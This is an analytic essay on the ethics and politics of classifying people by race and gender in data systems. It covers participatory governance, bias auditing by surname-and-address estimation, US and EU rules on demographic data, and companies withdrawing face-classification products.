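Hoffmann's most serious charge is that celebrating inclusion hides violence. By "data violence" she means material and symbolic harm that people inflict through data systems, an idea that extends Dean Spade's account of administrative violence to private companies. Being included in the data endangered the Choctaw, Creek and Eastern Cherokee peoples when American officials used special censuses to prepare their forced removal, and it endangered Japanese Americans when officials later used census data to help intern them. Hoffmann also draws on the political scientist Cynthia Enloe's work on how whole societies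 come to regard military values as normal. She argues that the language of inclusion similarly makes sorting people by data seem normal, which weakens resistance to the harm this does.

The history shows convincingly that being counted can be dangerous, but there is much less evidence that talk of inclusion weakens resistance. Hoffmann discusses a selection of mission statements, advertisements and product changes, which show what companies said but not how anyone reacted. One of her footnotes gives evidence against this claim. While she was revising the article in 2020, IBM said it would stop working on facial recognition, and Amazon and Microsoft announced that they would no longer sell it to police. All three had earlier been criticized for unequal error rates, and demands to stop had continued despite their promises to improve.

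Hoffmann accepts that Tinder's new options could reduce harm to individual users, but she objects that they leave trans women to manage their own safety. Even so, a trans woman who receives fewer abusive messages is better off.

Her argument about power is harder to answer, and it applies even to careful projects. People in Sony's benchmark could withdraw their pictures, but Sony had decided what the collection was for. If inclusion goes wrong because the organization that includes people keeps all the power, an obvious remedy is to give those people some of it.

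### From consultation to veto

Projects that call themselves participatory differ greatly in how much power they give participants. At the lowest level, people only supply labour or data, which *ONION* (2025) calls "participation as work". The table shows four higher levels, with an invented example of each for the Berlin machine.

| Level | What people can do | What it might mean in Berlin |
|---|---|---|
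| Consultation | Give opinions, which the organisation may ignore | BVG asks trans and non-binary passengers what they think of the machine |
| Co-design | Help choose the categories and features | Passengers decide which answers appear on the screen |
| Data governance | Decide who may use the data, and for what | A passengers' trust holds the photographs and can refuse a software company |
| Veto | Stop the project | BVG can't install the camera unless a passengers' council agrees |

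A group at one level may lack the powers listed above it. A council with a veto might have no say in the design of what it allows, and a trust that holds one set of photographs can't stop BVG from buying software trained on another.

*Govern, Map, Measure, Absorb* (Pandey and Saxena, 2026) cites a survey of more than 80 papers on participatory AI in which most projects only consulted people.

### What three communities could decide

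Queer in AI is a volunteer organisation with about 870 members, mostly students and researchers. Ovalle, Subramonian and colleagues (2023), in *Queer In AI*, describe how it dropped the roles of president and officers after two years and now organises mainly through online channels that any member can join. From 2020 it gave about $128,000 to 160 people for graduate school application costs, and deliberately did not judge who deserved help.

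The organisation also surveys its members, and the survey shows how a community might classify itself. People could write in their own answers on gender, ethnicity and sexual orientation. Organisers then sorted these into groups, let one answer count in several groups, and kept a separate heading for answers that no combination of groups described. To protect privacy, they did not publish exact numbers for options with fewer than four responses. Someone still had to decide where each answer belonged, as Keyes said would always be necessary, but the organisers who did so came from the community itself.

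Queer in AI can also refuse sponsorship and requests for its approval. In 2021, it agreed with Black in AI, a similar group, to drop Google as a sponsor, which cost it $20,000 a year. In 2022, it declined to approve the safety measures for EMNLP, a language technology conference in Abu Dhabi, partly because approval would have meant speaking for the entire queer community.

All these decisions concern the organisation's own affairs. Its members can't vote to take a gender classifier off the market, and few conferences have adopted its guidance on including queer people. The organisation also depends on the industry it criticises, since corporate sponsors provided about four fifths of its income in 2022.

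Indigenous peoples have made stronger claims to govern data about themselves. In 2019 the Global Indigenous Data Alliance, an international network, published the CARE principles of collective benefit, authority to control, responsibility and ethics. Authority to control means that a people should be able to govern its data through its own institutions. This principle directly addresses the San leaders' complaint about the genome study, which had relied on individual consent.

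*The urban right to AI* (2026) cites a Māori initiative that uses community protocols to protect language data and share the benefits. Te Hiku Media, a Māori broadcaster in New Zealand, does this with the recordings it uses to build speech recognition for the Māori language. It holds them under a licence based on guardianship, so it can refuse companies that want the recordings for their own purposes.

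This control is valuable partly because recordings of spoken Māori are scarce. Photographs of faces are plentiful, so a company that one community turns down can collect them from the web, much as IBM did from Flickr. The CARE principles also bind only organisations that adopt them, unless a law or contract gives them force.

The third case is co-design. Wang, Epps and colleagues (2025), in *AI for Abolition?*, worked with people who want to abolish prisons, which is a separate aim from abolishing classification. The researchers interviewed nine practitioners of restorative and transformative justice, who try to repair harm by bringing together the people involved instead of punishing someone. Six of them then joined a group session, where they checked the findings, heard a short introduction to AI and imagined tools that might help them mediate a conflict.

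The practitioners influenced what the tool would do. They wanted help with agendas, emails, notes and the statistics that funders demand, but they chose no tasks in which software would deal directly with the people in a dispute. The researchers also turned six principles from the interviews into 12 tests for language models, such as whether a model avoids words like "punishment".

But Wang and colleagues had set out to "design and deploy" a system based on a language model, and their plan has no step at which the practitioners could cancel it. That may matter little in this case, because a mediator who dislikes the tool can choose not to use it. It would matter much more with a camera, because people can't choose whether someone else's camera films them.

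### When participation changes little

Critics call the worst cases "participation washing". *RelAItionship Building* (2025) uses the term for projects that benefit the designers at the participants' expense and manufacture consent for undemocratic decisions. Pandey and Saxena looked for evidence of this in 22 documents about three American public systems.

Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, uses a program that scores families for the risk of child maltreatment. The county reported that it held six meetings about the project. Its evaluation listed the outside participants as staff, service providers, advocacy groups, foundations and a judge. None of the documents listed affected families as participants or addressed the objection that the program treats poverty as a sign of danger to children.

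Detroit police obtained face recognition software in 2017 without public input or city council approval. At a council meeting in September 2020, the activist Tawana Petty said the city was using the technology against Black residents while mostly white cities were banning it. The council renewed the contract. A 2021 law requires a public hearing and a council vote before the police can use new surveillance technology, but makes an exception for "exigent circumstances", which the police define for themselves.

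Pandey and Saxena explain these failures with what they call the legibility trap. Officials record participation in forms they can easily process, such as attendance figures or lists of concerns. A demand not to build the system fits none of these forms, so it drops out of the record. The explanation works well for Allegheny, where the county counted meetings and wrote down little of what people said. It is less convincing for Detroit. The account of Petty's speech comes from a local broadcaster, which is weak evidence of how officials recorded it. Her demand was also easy to understand, so the council may simply have disagreed with her.

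Oakland, California, went further than either. Its council may approve surveillance technology only after considering the advice of a Privacy Advisory Commission and finding that the benefits outweigh the costs. So participation has to come before the decision, and the council can refuse. But the commission only advises, and its nine members are volunteers without full-time staff. In 2021 a lawsuit alleged that the police and the city attorney's office had failed to hand over documents the commission had requested.

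Supporters of participation can reply that staying away leaves the design to others. Wang and colleagues make this case, arguing that a small elite with the money to build AI takes most of the benefit. Queer in AI offers some practical evidence. When conferences moved online during the pandemic, some registration systems required legal names, which could expose trans people's former names, and some chat software blocked the words "queer" and "lesbian". Its organisers worked with many conferences to fix such problems. A boycott would probably have taken longer to help the people attending.

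But those people wanted the conferences to take place. Participation is most useful when people want a service but it treats them badly. It does much less for someone who objects to the service itself, as Petty did. *Participatory AI* (2025) accepts that communities need ways to resist when participation is missing, captured by the organisers or too weak to overcome entrenched inequality.

### Who speaks, and whether they can say no

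The Detroit vote also exposed a disagreement among residents. Councilman James Tate defended the contract by saying that crime victims wanted every available tool. Pandey and Saxena think his argument reduced Petty's charge of racism to one preference among others. That is a fair criticism of the debate, but many crime victims in a majority-Black city are Black too. Petty and Tate could both claim to speak for people the technology affected, and inviting more residents would not by itself have shown which of them was right.

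A group needs a common position on a system only when its members can't each choose whether to use it. Suppose 600 of 1,000 trans passengers would like a gender-recognising ticket machine and 400 would hate it. If the camera works only when a passenger presses a button, the 600 can use it and the 400 can ignore it, so nobody has to decide for the whole group. If the camera classifies everyone who walks past, someone has to decide for all 1,000. A majority vote would impose the camera on 400 people, while requiring unanimous consent would let one person block it. This is a good reason to prefer systems that people switch on for themselves, and to demand much broader agreement for the rest.

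*The urban right to AI* recommends that cities involve residents when commissioning and buying a system, and also ask for their comments once it is running. A city that waits until the system is running has already signed a contract, which costs money to cancel.

A process that can't end in "do not build it" gives people control over details at most. Leslie and colleagues try to make room for refusal by counting it as a form of participation. This defends people who walk out against the accusation that they have nothing to contribute, but the organisers can still carry on without them. *The politics of data justice* criticises many participatory schemes for offering only "exit or voice", the economist Albert Hirschman's terms for leaving an organisation and complaining to it. People can escape a street camera only by avoiding the street, and Petty's complaint did not change the vote.

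A veto would give people more control, but a patients' group that blocked a collection of skin photographs might harm patients it did not represent. An elected council could also reasonably ask why an unelected commission should overrule it. One answer is that majorities often neglect minorities, who may bear most of the burden of police technology. This is persuasive in a city where Black residents can be outvoted, but less so in Detroit, where most residents are Black.

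Even a real veto would satisfy only some abolitionists. Hassein objects to face recognition mainly because the police control it, so changing who decides could address his objection. That change could not answer Keyes's argument from self-knowledge, because the approval of 600 passengers would not make the camera any better at classifying the other 400.

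## How can discrimination be detected if nobody is classified?

If a majority vote cannot justify classifying the passengers who object, an institution could stop classifying anyone by race or gender, whether on forms or with cameras. But it might still treat people unequally, and it would no longer have the records that could show this.

### A lender that records no race

Suppose 1,000 Black people and 1,000 white people apply to Lender A for a loan, and all of them are equally likely to repay. 750 of the Black applicants and 250 of the white ones live in the east of the city, and the other 250 Black and 750 white applicants live in the west. Lender A never asks about race. It approves 60% of applicants from the east and 80% from the west, perhaps because its software learned from old decisions that favoured western addresses.

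- Black applicants: (750 × 0.6 + 250 × 0.8) / 1,000 = 65% approved
- White applicants: (250 × 0.6 + 750 × 0.8) / 1,000 = 75% approved

At the white approval rate, another 100 Black applicants would have got a loan. But Lender A's files show only that it approved 600 of 1,000 applicants in the east and 800 of 1,000 in the west. The files would look the same if equal numbers of Black and white applicants had lived in each area, and both groups would then have had an approval rate of 70%. Nobody can tell from the files whether the gap is ten percentage points or zero.

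American lawyers call this kind of harm disparate impact. It occurs when a rule that doesn't mention race puts one racial group at a disadvantage without a good enough reason. In 1971 the US Supreme Court held in *Griggs v. Duke Power Co.* that such a rule can break employment law even if the employer did not intend to discriminate. Proving disparate impact normally requires comparing the groups.

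Andrus and Villeneuve (2022), in *Demographic-Reliant Algorithmic Fairness*, explain that a company might prefer not to measure discrimination because, if it finds some, it may become legally liable unless it has a plan to fix the problem.

The US tax agency, the IRS, has the same problem as Lender A. It does not ask taxpayers their race, so it can't use race to choose whom to audit. Hadi Elzayn and colleagues nevertheless estimated in *Measuring and Mitigating Racial Disparities in Tax Audits* (2023) that it audited Black taxpayers at 2.9 to 4.7 times the rate of everyone else. The head of the IRS later told Congress that the agency's own early findings also suggested it audited Black taxpayers at a higher rate. To make their comparison, Elzayn and colleagues had to guess each taxpayer's race.

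### Guessing race from a surname and an address

A common way to guess is Bayesian Improved Surname Geocoding, or BISG. It uses two facts from the US census: the racial make-up of the people who share a surname, and where people of each race live. The formula is:

P(race | surname, place) ∝ P(race | surname) × P(place | race)

The vertical bar means "given", so P(race | surname) is the chance that someone is of a certain race given their surname. The symbol ∝ means "is proportional to". An analyst calculates the right-hand side for every race and then scales the results so they add up to 100%.

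Suppose half the people who share a woman's surname are Black and half are white. Suppose also that her neighbourhood is home to 0.3% of all Black people in the country and 0.1% of all white people.

- Black: 0.5 × 0.003 = 0.0015
- White: 0.5 × 0.001 = 0.0005

The two results add up to 0.0020, and 0.0015 / 0.0020 is 75%. The formula therefore gives a 75% chance that she is Black and a 25% chance that she is white.

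The calculation assumes that, among people of the same race, surname is unrelated to where someone lives. It can also go wrong when someone takes a spouse's surname. Many Black and white Americans share English surnames, so the method often relies mainly on addresses to tell them apart, which works better in segregated cities. It is also limited to the census categories. Andrus and Villeneuve point out that it puts Asian Americans and Pacific Islanders into one group, which can hide the problems of smaller communities within it.

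### How wrong guesses change the result

An auditor with these probabilities still has to decide how to use them. One option is to label everyone with their most likely race. Another is to count each person partly in each racial group, so that someone with a 75% chance of being Black counts as three quarters of a Black applicant and one quarter of a white one.

Suppose the formula gives every applicant in the east a 75% chance of being Black and every applicant in the west a 25% chance, which matches the real population. Lender B serves the same city and approves 60% of Black applicants and 80% of white applicants, wherever they live. The table shows the gap in approval rates in percentage points.

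| Lender | True gap | Gap when the auditor labels everyone | Gap when the auditor splits everyone |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, which treats the east worse | 10 | 20 | 10 |
| B, which treats Black applicants worse everywhere | 20 | 10 | 5 |

For Lender A, labelling doubles the measured gap, because it counts the Black applicants in the west, who did relatively well, as white. For Lender B, both methods hide much of the discrimination, because they mix white applicants' approvals into the Black total and Black applicants' refusals into the white total.

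Jiahao Chen and colleagues showed in *Fairness Under Unawareness* (2019) that splitting gives the right answer if race makes no further difference to the outcome among people with the same estimated probability. That is true of Lender A but not of Lender B. The researchers also tested both methods on real mortgage applications, guessing race from location alone. Labelling generally exaggerated the disparity, by an amount that depended heavily on the threshold, while splitting tended to understate it.

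These errors are serious, but knowing their likely direction makes them manageable. The tax study gave a range because one of its methods probably produced too low a figure and another too high. Even at the low figure, the IRS audited Black taxpayers almost three times as often as others.

The guesses are much less suitable for decisions about individuals. Of the people given a 75% probability of being Black, one in four is not Black. This matters little to an auditor who wants a total, but a lot to a court that wants to compensate the victims.

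### Meta's housing advertisements

Meta, the owner of Facebook, uses the method to correct its own software. When a landlord advertises a flat on Facebook, the landlord can choose a broad audience, but Meta's software decides which people in that audience see the advertisement. In 2022 the US Justice Department alleged that this software discriminated by race and sex, and Meta agreed to change it. The system it introduced in January 2023 works roughly like this:

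1. After enough people have seen a housing advertisement, Meta uses surnames and locations to estimate their racial make-up as a group. It adds random noise to the figures so that they reveal little about any individual.
2. It compares the result with the make-up of everyone who could have seen the advertisement.
3. If the two differ too much, the software changes how it bids to show the advertisement from then on, and Meta measures again.

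The settlement required the difference in estimated race to be 10% or less for 81% of the advertisements covered by the end of 2023. The target for sex was 91.7% of advertisements.

The Lender B example suggests caution, since a small difference between estimated racial groups can conceal a larger one between actual groups. Still, if Meta had refused to estimate anyone's race, neither it nor the government could have checked whether its software was steering Black users away from housing.

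Meta's history also shows why people distrust such estimates. Facebook used to infer its users' "ethnic affinity" and let advertisers target people by it. Andrus and Villeneuve cite this as an example of the backlash that follows when people learn of such guesses. The company has also used similar inferences to stop its software from singling people out.

### What the people counted stand to lose

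Andrus and Villeneuve wrote their paper for the Partnership on AI, a non-profit with some corporate funding. They accept that testing for discrimination usually requires demographic data, but argue that collecting it can harm the people it is meant to protect.

The most obvious danger for individuals is that someone uses the data to discriminate against or deport them. Organisations can also use data for a purpose that nobody mentioned when collecting it. In 2019 the US government developed PATTERN, a program that used demographic data and criminal records to estimate prisoners' risk of reoffending and recommend activities that might reduce it. In March 2020, officials told federal prisons to use it in deciding which prisoners could move to home confinement during the pandemic. Andrus and Villeneuve recommend that organisations check back with people about how their data has been used and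 whether it may be kept.

Other risks fall on whole groups, including members who never gave any data. Immigration officials bought location data from mobile phones and used it to model the movements of undocumented immigrants. If some people reveal their immigration status, an agency can look for others who move in similar ways. Surveillance can also discourage people from disclosing information about themselves. When users of the gay dating app Grindr learned that it had shared their HIV status with other companies, far fewer of them disclosed their status.

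The categories can also mislead researchers. If a table shows that Black patients do worse, readers may conclude that being Black causes the illness and overlook how doctors treat Black patients. Andrus and Villeneuve describe this as studying race instead of racism.

They also warn that whoever holds the data gets to define fairness. A company could pick a convenient measure, adjust its software until the figures match and announce that the software is fair. Insurers similarly promoted "actuarial fairness", the idea that each person should pay for their own risk, which allowed them to charge some demographic groups more and call this fair.

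The paper considers several safeguards, and the table sets out what each leaves unsolved.

| Safeguard | How it works | What it leaves unsolved |
|---|---|---|
| Anonymised records | Analysts make details such as age less precise until nobody's combination is unique | The changes can distort the results, and some people may still be identifiable |
| Differential privacy | Analysts add random noise, so that one person's presence hardly affects the result | The noise can swamp small groups |
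| Encrypted calculation | Several organisations compute totals without seeing anyone's answer | People have no say over the categories or the purpose |
| Data cooperative or trust | Members, or a trustee acting for them, decide who may use the data | Non-members can still suffer, and poor people may feel the most pressure to sell their data |

The technical methods keep people's data private, whereas a cooperative or trust gives them some control over it. Andrus and Villeneuve favour combining the two, but they concede that few companies will deal with a trust unless the law or public pressure forces them to, which is a large gap in the proposal.

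### The American campaign against racial data

On 8 December 2026 the US Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), which enforces the laws against discrimination at work, voted 2–1 to stop collecting demographic data from employers about their workers (Hsu, 2026, *Trump's EEOC overturns 1966 rule requiring companies to report workers' race*). The reporting rule applied to tens of thousands of companies (Associated Press, 2026, *US civil rights agency drops 60-year-old requirement*).

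Greene (2026) explains in *Trump Administration Moves to Stop Collecting Demographic Data on U.S. Workers* that employers with at least 100 workers and federal contractors with at least 50 had to report each year how many workers they had by sex and by race or ethnicity in ten broad job categories. The instructions preferred workers' own answers, but employers could classify by sight anyone who declined to give one, so even under this civil rights measure workers could not fully refuse to be classified.

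*US civil rights agency moves to end demographic data collection* (Olson and Savage, 2026) reports that the commission used the figures to decide where to concentrate enforcement and to inform some investigations. Its chair, Andrea Lucas, argued that the reports might promote racial stereotyping and encourage employers to discriminate to diversify their workforces. The commission also called the reports burdensome and unnecessary for enforcing the law. Kalpana Kotagal, the only Democrat on the commission, said ending them would mean "kneecapping its ability to protect workers".

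As Lucas says, an employer embarrassed by its figures might illegally prefer Black candidates. But the figures would also help expose such a preference, so white workers who suspect one have lost evidence too.

*Race-Conscious Data* (Lin, 2026) describes the decision as part of a longer campaign. In 2003 Californians rejected, by 64% to 36%, a "Racial Privacy Initiative" that would have stopped their state from collecting most racial data. Twenty years later *Project 2025*, a conservative plan for the next presidency, suggested that civil rights law forbids employers to ask about race even when answering is voluntary. It criticized employers for forcing people into "categories that do not fully reflect their racial and ethnic heritage", a description of the problem that many critics of racial classification by computer would agree with.

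The plan's supporters wanted something very different from what those critics want. In January 2025 President Trump revoked the order that had required federal contractors to ensure equal opportunity and report on their workforces. That April he made it government policy to eliminate liability for disparate impact as far as possible. Black applicants like Lender A's would then have a weaker legal claim and less evidence to support it.

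In August 2025 the same administration ordered universities to give the government more data on applicants' race and grades. Lin calls the policy of suppressing information about race "race-silencing" and argues that officials apply it selectively. The order is good evidence for this, because an administration that objected to racial classification in itself would not have issued it.

Lin sorts attitudes to racial data into six camps. "Race-Conscious Dignitarians", for example, want to use it against racial subordination, while "Liberal Data Guardians" mainly want to protect it as sensitive information. "Colorblind Regressives" oppose measures that take account of race, and "Techno-Authoritarians" want to merge government records for surveillance. The names make Lin's sympathies clear. The scheme also has no obvious place for Hassein, who wants both to end racial subordination and to keep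 Black faces out of a database. People with opposite aims can object to keeping the same data, so it makes sense to ask what else they would do about discrimination.

Lin considers abuse by the government the greatest danger of racial data and, like Hoffmann, cites the internment of Japanese Americans. When a government tracks immigrants and its critics, that is a good reason to withhold lists of names but a weaker reason to end the employers' reports, which contained totals.

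Without any racial data, nobody could tell whether the 1964 Civil Rights Act had worked. Lin cites figures showing that Black men earned 59% as much as white men just before the act's employment rules took effect, 70% by 1976 and about 75% in 2024. National surveys can still produce such figures, but the commission can't use them to decide which employers to investigate.

### European rules on testing for bias

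In the European Union, a company that wants to test for racial bias may not be allowed to hold the data it needs. The EU's general privacy law prohibits the use of data revealing someone's racial or ethnic origin, health or sexual orientation unless an exception applies. The prohibition does not cover gender. Lin cites a 2023 ruling against Meta in which the EU's highest court applied the prohibition to data that can reveal someone's origin, even if the company did not mean to collect such information. Estimating someone's origin from their surname and address would probably need an exception too.

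The EU's AI Act originally provided one for the developers of high-risk systems, such as software that ranks job applicants. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) has widened it. Under a new Article 4a, organisations that use high-risk systems may also process sensitive data to find and correct bias, as may developers and users of other AI systems. The change took effect on 27 July 2026, according to IAPP's *Rewriting the rules of AI*. All of them have to meet six conditions:

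1. Other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would not do the job.
2. The organisation limits re-use of the data and protects it with measures such as replacing names with codes.
3. Only authorised people have access, under a duty of confidentiality, and the organisation documents that access.
4. No other party receives or sees the data.
5. The organisation deletes the data once it has corrected the bias or the retention period ends, whichever comes first.
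6. Its records explain why it needed sensitive data.

In January 2026, the EU's data protection authorities advised lawmakers to allow such processing only where strictly necessary and within clear limits, according to the National Law Review. Negotiators then restored the "strict necessity" standard to the text, as Mondaq's *Digital Omnibus on AI* reports.

The conditions address many of Andrus and Villeneuve's worries about leaks and re-use, but they may make some audits harder. The fourth condition seems to rule out sharing the data with an independent auditor or a data trust. Under the fifth, a company that wants to check a year later whether the bias has returned may have to collect the data again.

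The wider exception also does not require companies to look for discrimination, though it now allows more of them to do so. Developers of high-risk systems have a separate obligation to look for bias, but the same reform postponed the rules for those systems.

### Whether the categories should exist

All these audits rely on racial or gender categories, and some philosophers doubt that a just society would have them.

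Kwame Anthony Appiah argued in a 1985 essay, "The Uncompleted Argument", that there are no races, because nothing in human biology does what people expect race to do. In *Color Conscious* (1996), written with Amy Gutmann, he added that racial identities still exist. People label one another, treat one another according to the labels and build their lives partly around them. He accepted that Black people can use a shared identity to resist racism, but worried that expectations about how a Black person should live could themselves become oppressive.

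On this view, Lender B can refuse people for being Black even though races do not exist, because it only has to believe that they do. Lin describes a "race-denying" camp that demands that nobody record race because it does not exist. Appiah's work shows that someone can agree that race does not exist and still reject that demand.

In a 2000 paper, "Gender and Race: (What) Are They? (What) Do We Want Them To Be?", Sally Haslanger proposed that, roughly, a woman is someone whom society subordinates because of bodily features that people take as signs of a female role in reproduction. She gave a parallel account of race, based on features that people link to ancestry from a particular region. By her definition, a fully just society would contain females but no women. The category would disappear because the injustice had ended, so deleting "woman" from pay statistics while women are still paid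 less would not make society more just.

Katharine Jenkins objected in 2016 that this definition leaves out trans women whom others do not see and treat as women. In "Against Abolition" (2019), Matthew Cull argues against abolishing gender. Many trans people value their gender and have fought to have it recognised, so a movement that aims to end gender threatens something they need. Haslanger could answer that she aims to end the hierarchy, and that genders of equal standing might replace the present ones. That would answer part of the objection, but it would offer little reassurance to a trans woman who wants to be recognised as a woman now.

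The disagreement affects which questions belong on a form. A researcher studying subordination as Haslanger understands it needs to know how others see and treat people. Cull's concern is a reason to record what people say about themselves. A survey of pay might need both kinds of information, just as research on race may need to measure more than one dimension of race.

### Getting by with fewer labels

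Someone who dislikes both compulsory records and guesses has several alternatives, but none of them works everywhere.

The first is to ask people and let them refuse. This respects Keyes's argument from self-knowledge, and Andrus and Villeneuve expect it to produce the most accurate labels. But many people won't answer, and those who do may differ from the rest. Suppose Lender B asks applicants their race after telling them its decision, and half of the successful applicants answer but only a fifth of the unsuccessful ones. Among those who answer, about 79% of Black applicants and 91% of white applicants got a loan, so the gap looks like 12 points when it is actually 20. Lender B could ask before deciding, but then applicants may fear that their answers will count against them.

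An auditor could avoid labeling individuals by comparing areas. Lender B approves 65% of applicants in the mostly Black east and 75% in the mostly white west, which is enough to raise suspicion. But a lender that treated everyone within each area alike could have the same two approval rates, and its racial gap would be only 5 points. A regulator can therefore use area figures to decide where to look, but not to determine how large the discrimination is.

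Outsiders can also use invented people to test an institution for discrimination. In a study published in 2017, Benjamin Edelman, Michael Luca and Dan Svirsky sent booking requests to about 6,400 Airbnb hosts from fictional guests who differed only in name. Hosts were about 16% less likely to accept guests with distinctively Black names than those with distinctively white ones. The researchers had to decide which names sounded Black but did not have to classify any real guest.

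This kind of test is good at catching people who react to a name. It would miss Lender A's discrimination, because two fictional applicants with the same address would get the same answer. It also works badly when a decision depends on years of real records, as a tax audit does.

Airbnb later measured the problem by having an outside partner judge what race users appeared to be from their names and photographs, then using anonymised records to compare how often their bookings succeeded. In 2021, the success rate was 94.1% for guests perceived as white and 91.4% for guests perceived as Black. Perceived race suits this purpose better than self-reported race, because hosts were also strangers judging guests by names and pictures. But Airbnb chose the partner, the method and what to publish.

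The last alternative is to change the institution without measuring anything. If Lender A's managers suspect that addresses are the problem, they can stop using them immediately. Andrus and Villeneuve argue that some systems do most of their harm by being in use at all, and that gathering data on their bias would distract from the case for ending them. Hassein would make this argument about police face recognition. This approach works best when people already know which practice is harmful and can stop it completely.

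Abolishing a classification is riskier when the institution that used it carries on and people adapt their behaviour. Many American states and cities have stopped employers from asking about criminal records on job applications, partly to help Black men. Amanda Agan and Sonja Starr sent out about 15,000 fictional applications in New Jersey and New York City before and after such laws took effect, and published the results in 2018. Among employers that had asked about criminal records, white applicants received 7% more replies than similar Black applicants before the employers removed the question, and 43% more afterwards. Employers who could no longer ask had apparently begun to assume that Black applicants had criminal records.

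## What has refusal achieved in practice?

Some refusals to build, sell or submit to race and gender classifiers have ended a system for good. More often, the system has survived with a different supplier or in a use that the refusal did not cover. Refusal can also backfire, as a ban on asking about criminal records can, because whoever wanted the information may find another way to get it.

### Refusal as a method

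Barabas (2022), in *Refusal in Data Ethics*, draws on her research on American courts to describe two forms of refusal. In the first, "refusal as resistance", engineers and researchers decline work that would make a harmful system more efficient or more respectable. Barabas addresses experts because they can usually turn a project down, whereas people are entered into police databases without being asked. She concedes that a well-paid engineer can refuse more easily than an hourly data-entry worker.

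In the second form, "re-centering the margins", experts then give money and decision-making power to the people affected, and support those people's existing work without taking it over.

In 2016 Barabas was on a team that wanted to build a tool for checking pretrial risk assessments, which estimate the risk of releasing a defendant before trial. The team invited community organisers to help design it, but the organisers refused, arguing that inaccurate scores mattered less than a punitive courtroom culture. The researchers instead built a tool that estimated the risk that a given judge would unlawfully detain someone.

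The organisers' refusal stopped one product and led to another that still scored people, this time judges. Something similar could happen with face recognition. If a police force asks a researcher to equalise its program's error rates, the researcher could offer instead to study whom its officers choose to scan.

Researchers can also lose opportunities by refusing. A government official suggested that Barabas's team use court records to evaluate electronic monitoring, which might have helped them get other data they wanted. The team declined after James Kilgore, a researcher who campaigns against electronic monitoring, warned them that such records left out too much. A widely cited earlier study had adjusted for 122 factors, but not for employment, housing or the strictness of the supervising officer.

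The Feminist Data Manifest-No also proposes alternatives to what it refuses. Ten scholars, including Hoffmann, drafted the declaration after a workshop in August 2019. Each of its 32 refusals, reprinted in *The Feminist Data Manifest-NO* (Sutherland, Cifor and colleagues, 2023), comes with a commitment. The ninth, for example, refuses systems that block people who won't hand over their data, and commits the signatories to making "no" a real option. The fifteenth refuses to treat consent as a single click, and commits them to consent that is "Freely given, Reversible, Informed, Enthusiastic, and Specific", a standard borrowed from the health organisation Planned Parenthood.

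Those two commitments are specific enough to test a product against. The Berlin ticket machine meets the ninth commitment, since women could get the discount elsewhere without facing a camera. A camera that classifies everyone who walks past meets neither. Other commitments, such as recognising personhood "as a feminist data value", are too general to settle what a designer should do. The declaration also doesn't bind anyone who hasn't adopted it.

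In the same chapter, Jas Rault describes the Pollution Reporter app, an example of a commitment put into practice. Indigenous researchers and their colleagues in Toronto designed it to help people living near Ontario's oil refineries connect health problems with particular companies. The app collects no data about its users, so residents can complain about the pollution without documenting their own illnesses for researchers.

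### Why organisations give up a system

Johnson, Andalibi and colleagues (2024), in *The Fall of an Algorithm*, studied 40 campaigns to make an organisation stop building or using an algorithm. The cases ranged from chatbots to predictive policing, and 16 took place outside the United States. The campaigns tended to go through six phases, though not always in this order:

1. **Discovery:** people learn that the system exists, or that it does harm.
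2. **Diagnosis:** critics test it or request records about it.
3. **Dissemination:** they take their findings to the press, social media or the street.
4. **Dialogue:** the owner answers, often by denying the problem first.
5. **Decision:** the owner, a court or a legislature repairs the system, abandons it or leaves it alone.
6. **Death:** the owner winds the system down, and people may seek redress for what it did to them.

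Organisations abandoned 24 of the 40 systems. This proportion does not show how often campaigns succeed in general, because the researchers picked cases with plenty of public documentation. They also counted a product as abandoned if one customer had dropped it, even if others still used it.

Most of the abandoned systems ended because their owners chose to stop using them. Public pressure could bring about that decision quickly. Oregon's human services department had spent four years on a program that scored families for the risk of child maltreatment, and decided to drop it two weeks after an Associated Press story. Court cases took much longer. Lawyers in Idaho spent 2,000 hours and more than $40,000 on experts to win a settlement over a program that had cut disabled people's home care.

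Consumer products were withdrawn faster than systems that organisations used on other people. Someone who gets a bad answer from a chatbot knows about it and can post it online, but someone police search for in a database may never find out. Products that nothing else depended on were also easier to abandon. Both findings suggest that a gender label in a photo service should be easier to get rid of than a national police database, which is roughly what has happened.

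Johnson and colleagues also found that large audits were highly effective, and that many organisations cited *Gender Shades* when they stopped selling or using face recognition. Barabas, however, warns against trying to "prove" harm with numbers. She argues that such research rarely brings accountability, and that officials demand far more proof to end a harmful practice than to expand one. The disagreement is partly about who has to be persuaded. A company may respond to embarrassing error rates to protect its reputation, while courts and police forces, which Barabas mostly writes about, can more easily ignore them.

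### Three companies withdraw

Three companies have withdrawn software that classified people from photographs.

| Company | What it withdrew | Reason it gave | What it kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google, 2020 | "Man" and "woman" labels in Cloud Vision, its service for describing pictures | Nobody can infer a person's gender from appearance | Face detection and estimates of emotion |
| IBM, 2020 | General-purpose face recognition and face-analysis software | Opposition to mass surveillance, racial profiling and human rights violations | Support for existing customers |
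| Microsoft, 2022 | Estimates of gender, age, emotion, smile, hair, facial hair and make-up | Customers could use them to stereotype people, discriminate or deny services | Face detection, face recognition for approved customers, and the withdrawn features in some accessibility apps |

Google's reason comes closest to Keyes's argument, since it would hold however accurate the labels were. The company told VentureBeat that the service would return a label such as "person" instead of a gender label (*Google Cloud AI removes gender labels from Cloud Vision API*). Morgan Klaus Scheuerman welcomed the change but thought Google was trying to set itself apart from its competitors. Google had less to lose than they did because it had never sold a separate gender classifier.

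Google has not applied this principle to emotions. Its documentation for Cloud Vision describes a feature that rates how likely a face is to show joy, sorrow, anger or surprise, but it is unclear why feelings can be read from appearance if gender can't.

Microsoft retired its emotion estimates, partly because researchers don't agree on what emotions are or whether faces reveal them in the same way everywhere. According to Microsoft's *Responsible AI investments and safeguards for facial recognition*, new customers lost access to all the features it lists on 21 June 2022, and existing customers had until 30 June 2023. Microsoft went further than Scheuerman and his co-authors had asked in 2019, because it also removed the specific labels, such as hair and make-up, that they had proposed as a substitute for gender.

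Microsoft stopped selling features such as gender classification to other companies, but said it would keep using them in accessibility apps like Seeing AI, which describes a blind user's surroundings. This exception is reasonable because sighted people already form such impressions, though the person being described still has no say in it. In the same announcement, Microsoft chose to reform face recognition rather than withdraw it. It required customers to apply for access and promised to collect more data to reduce differences in performance between demographic groups.

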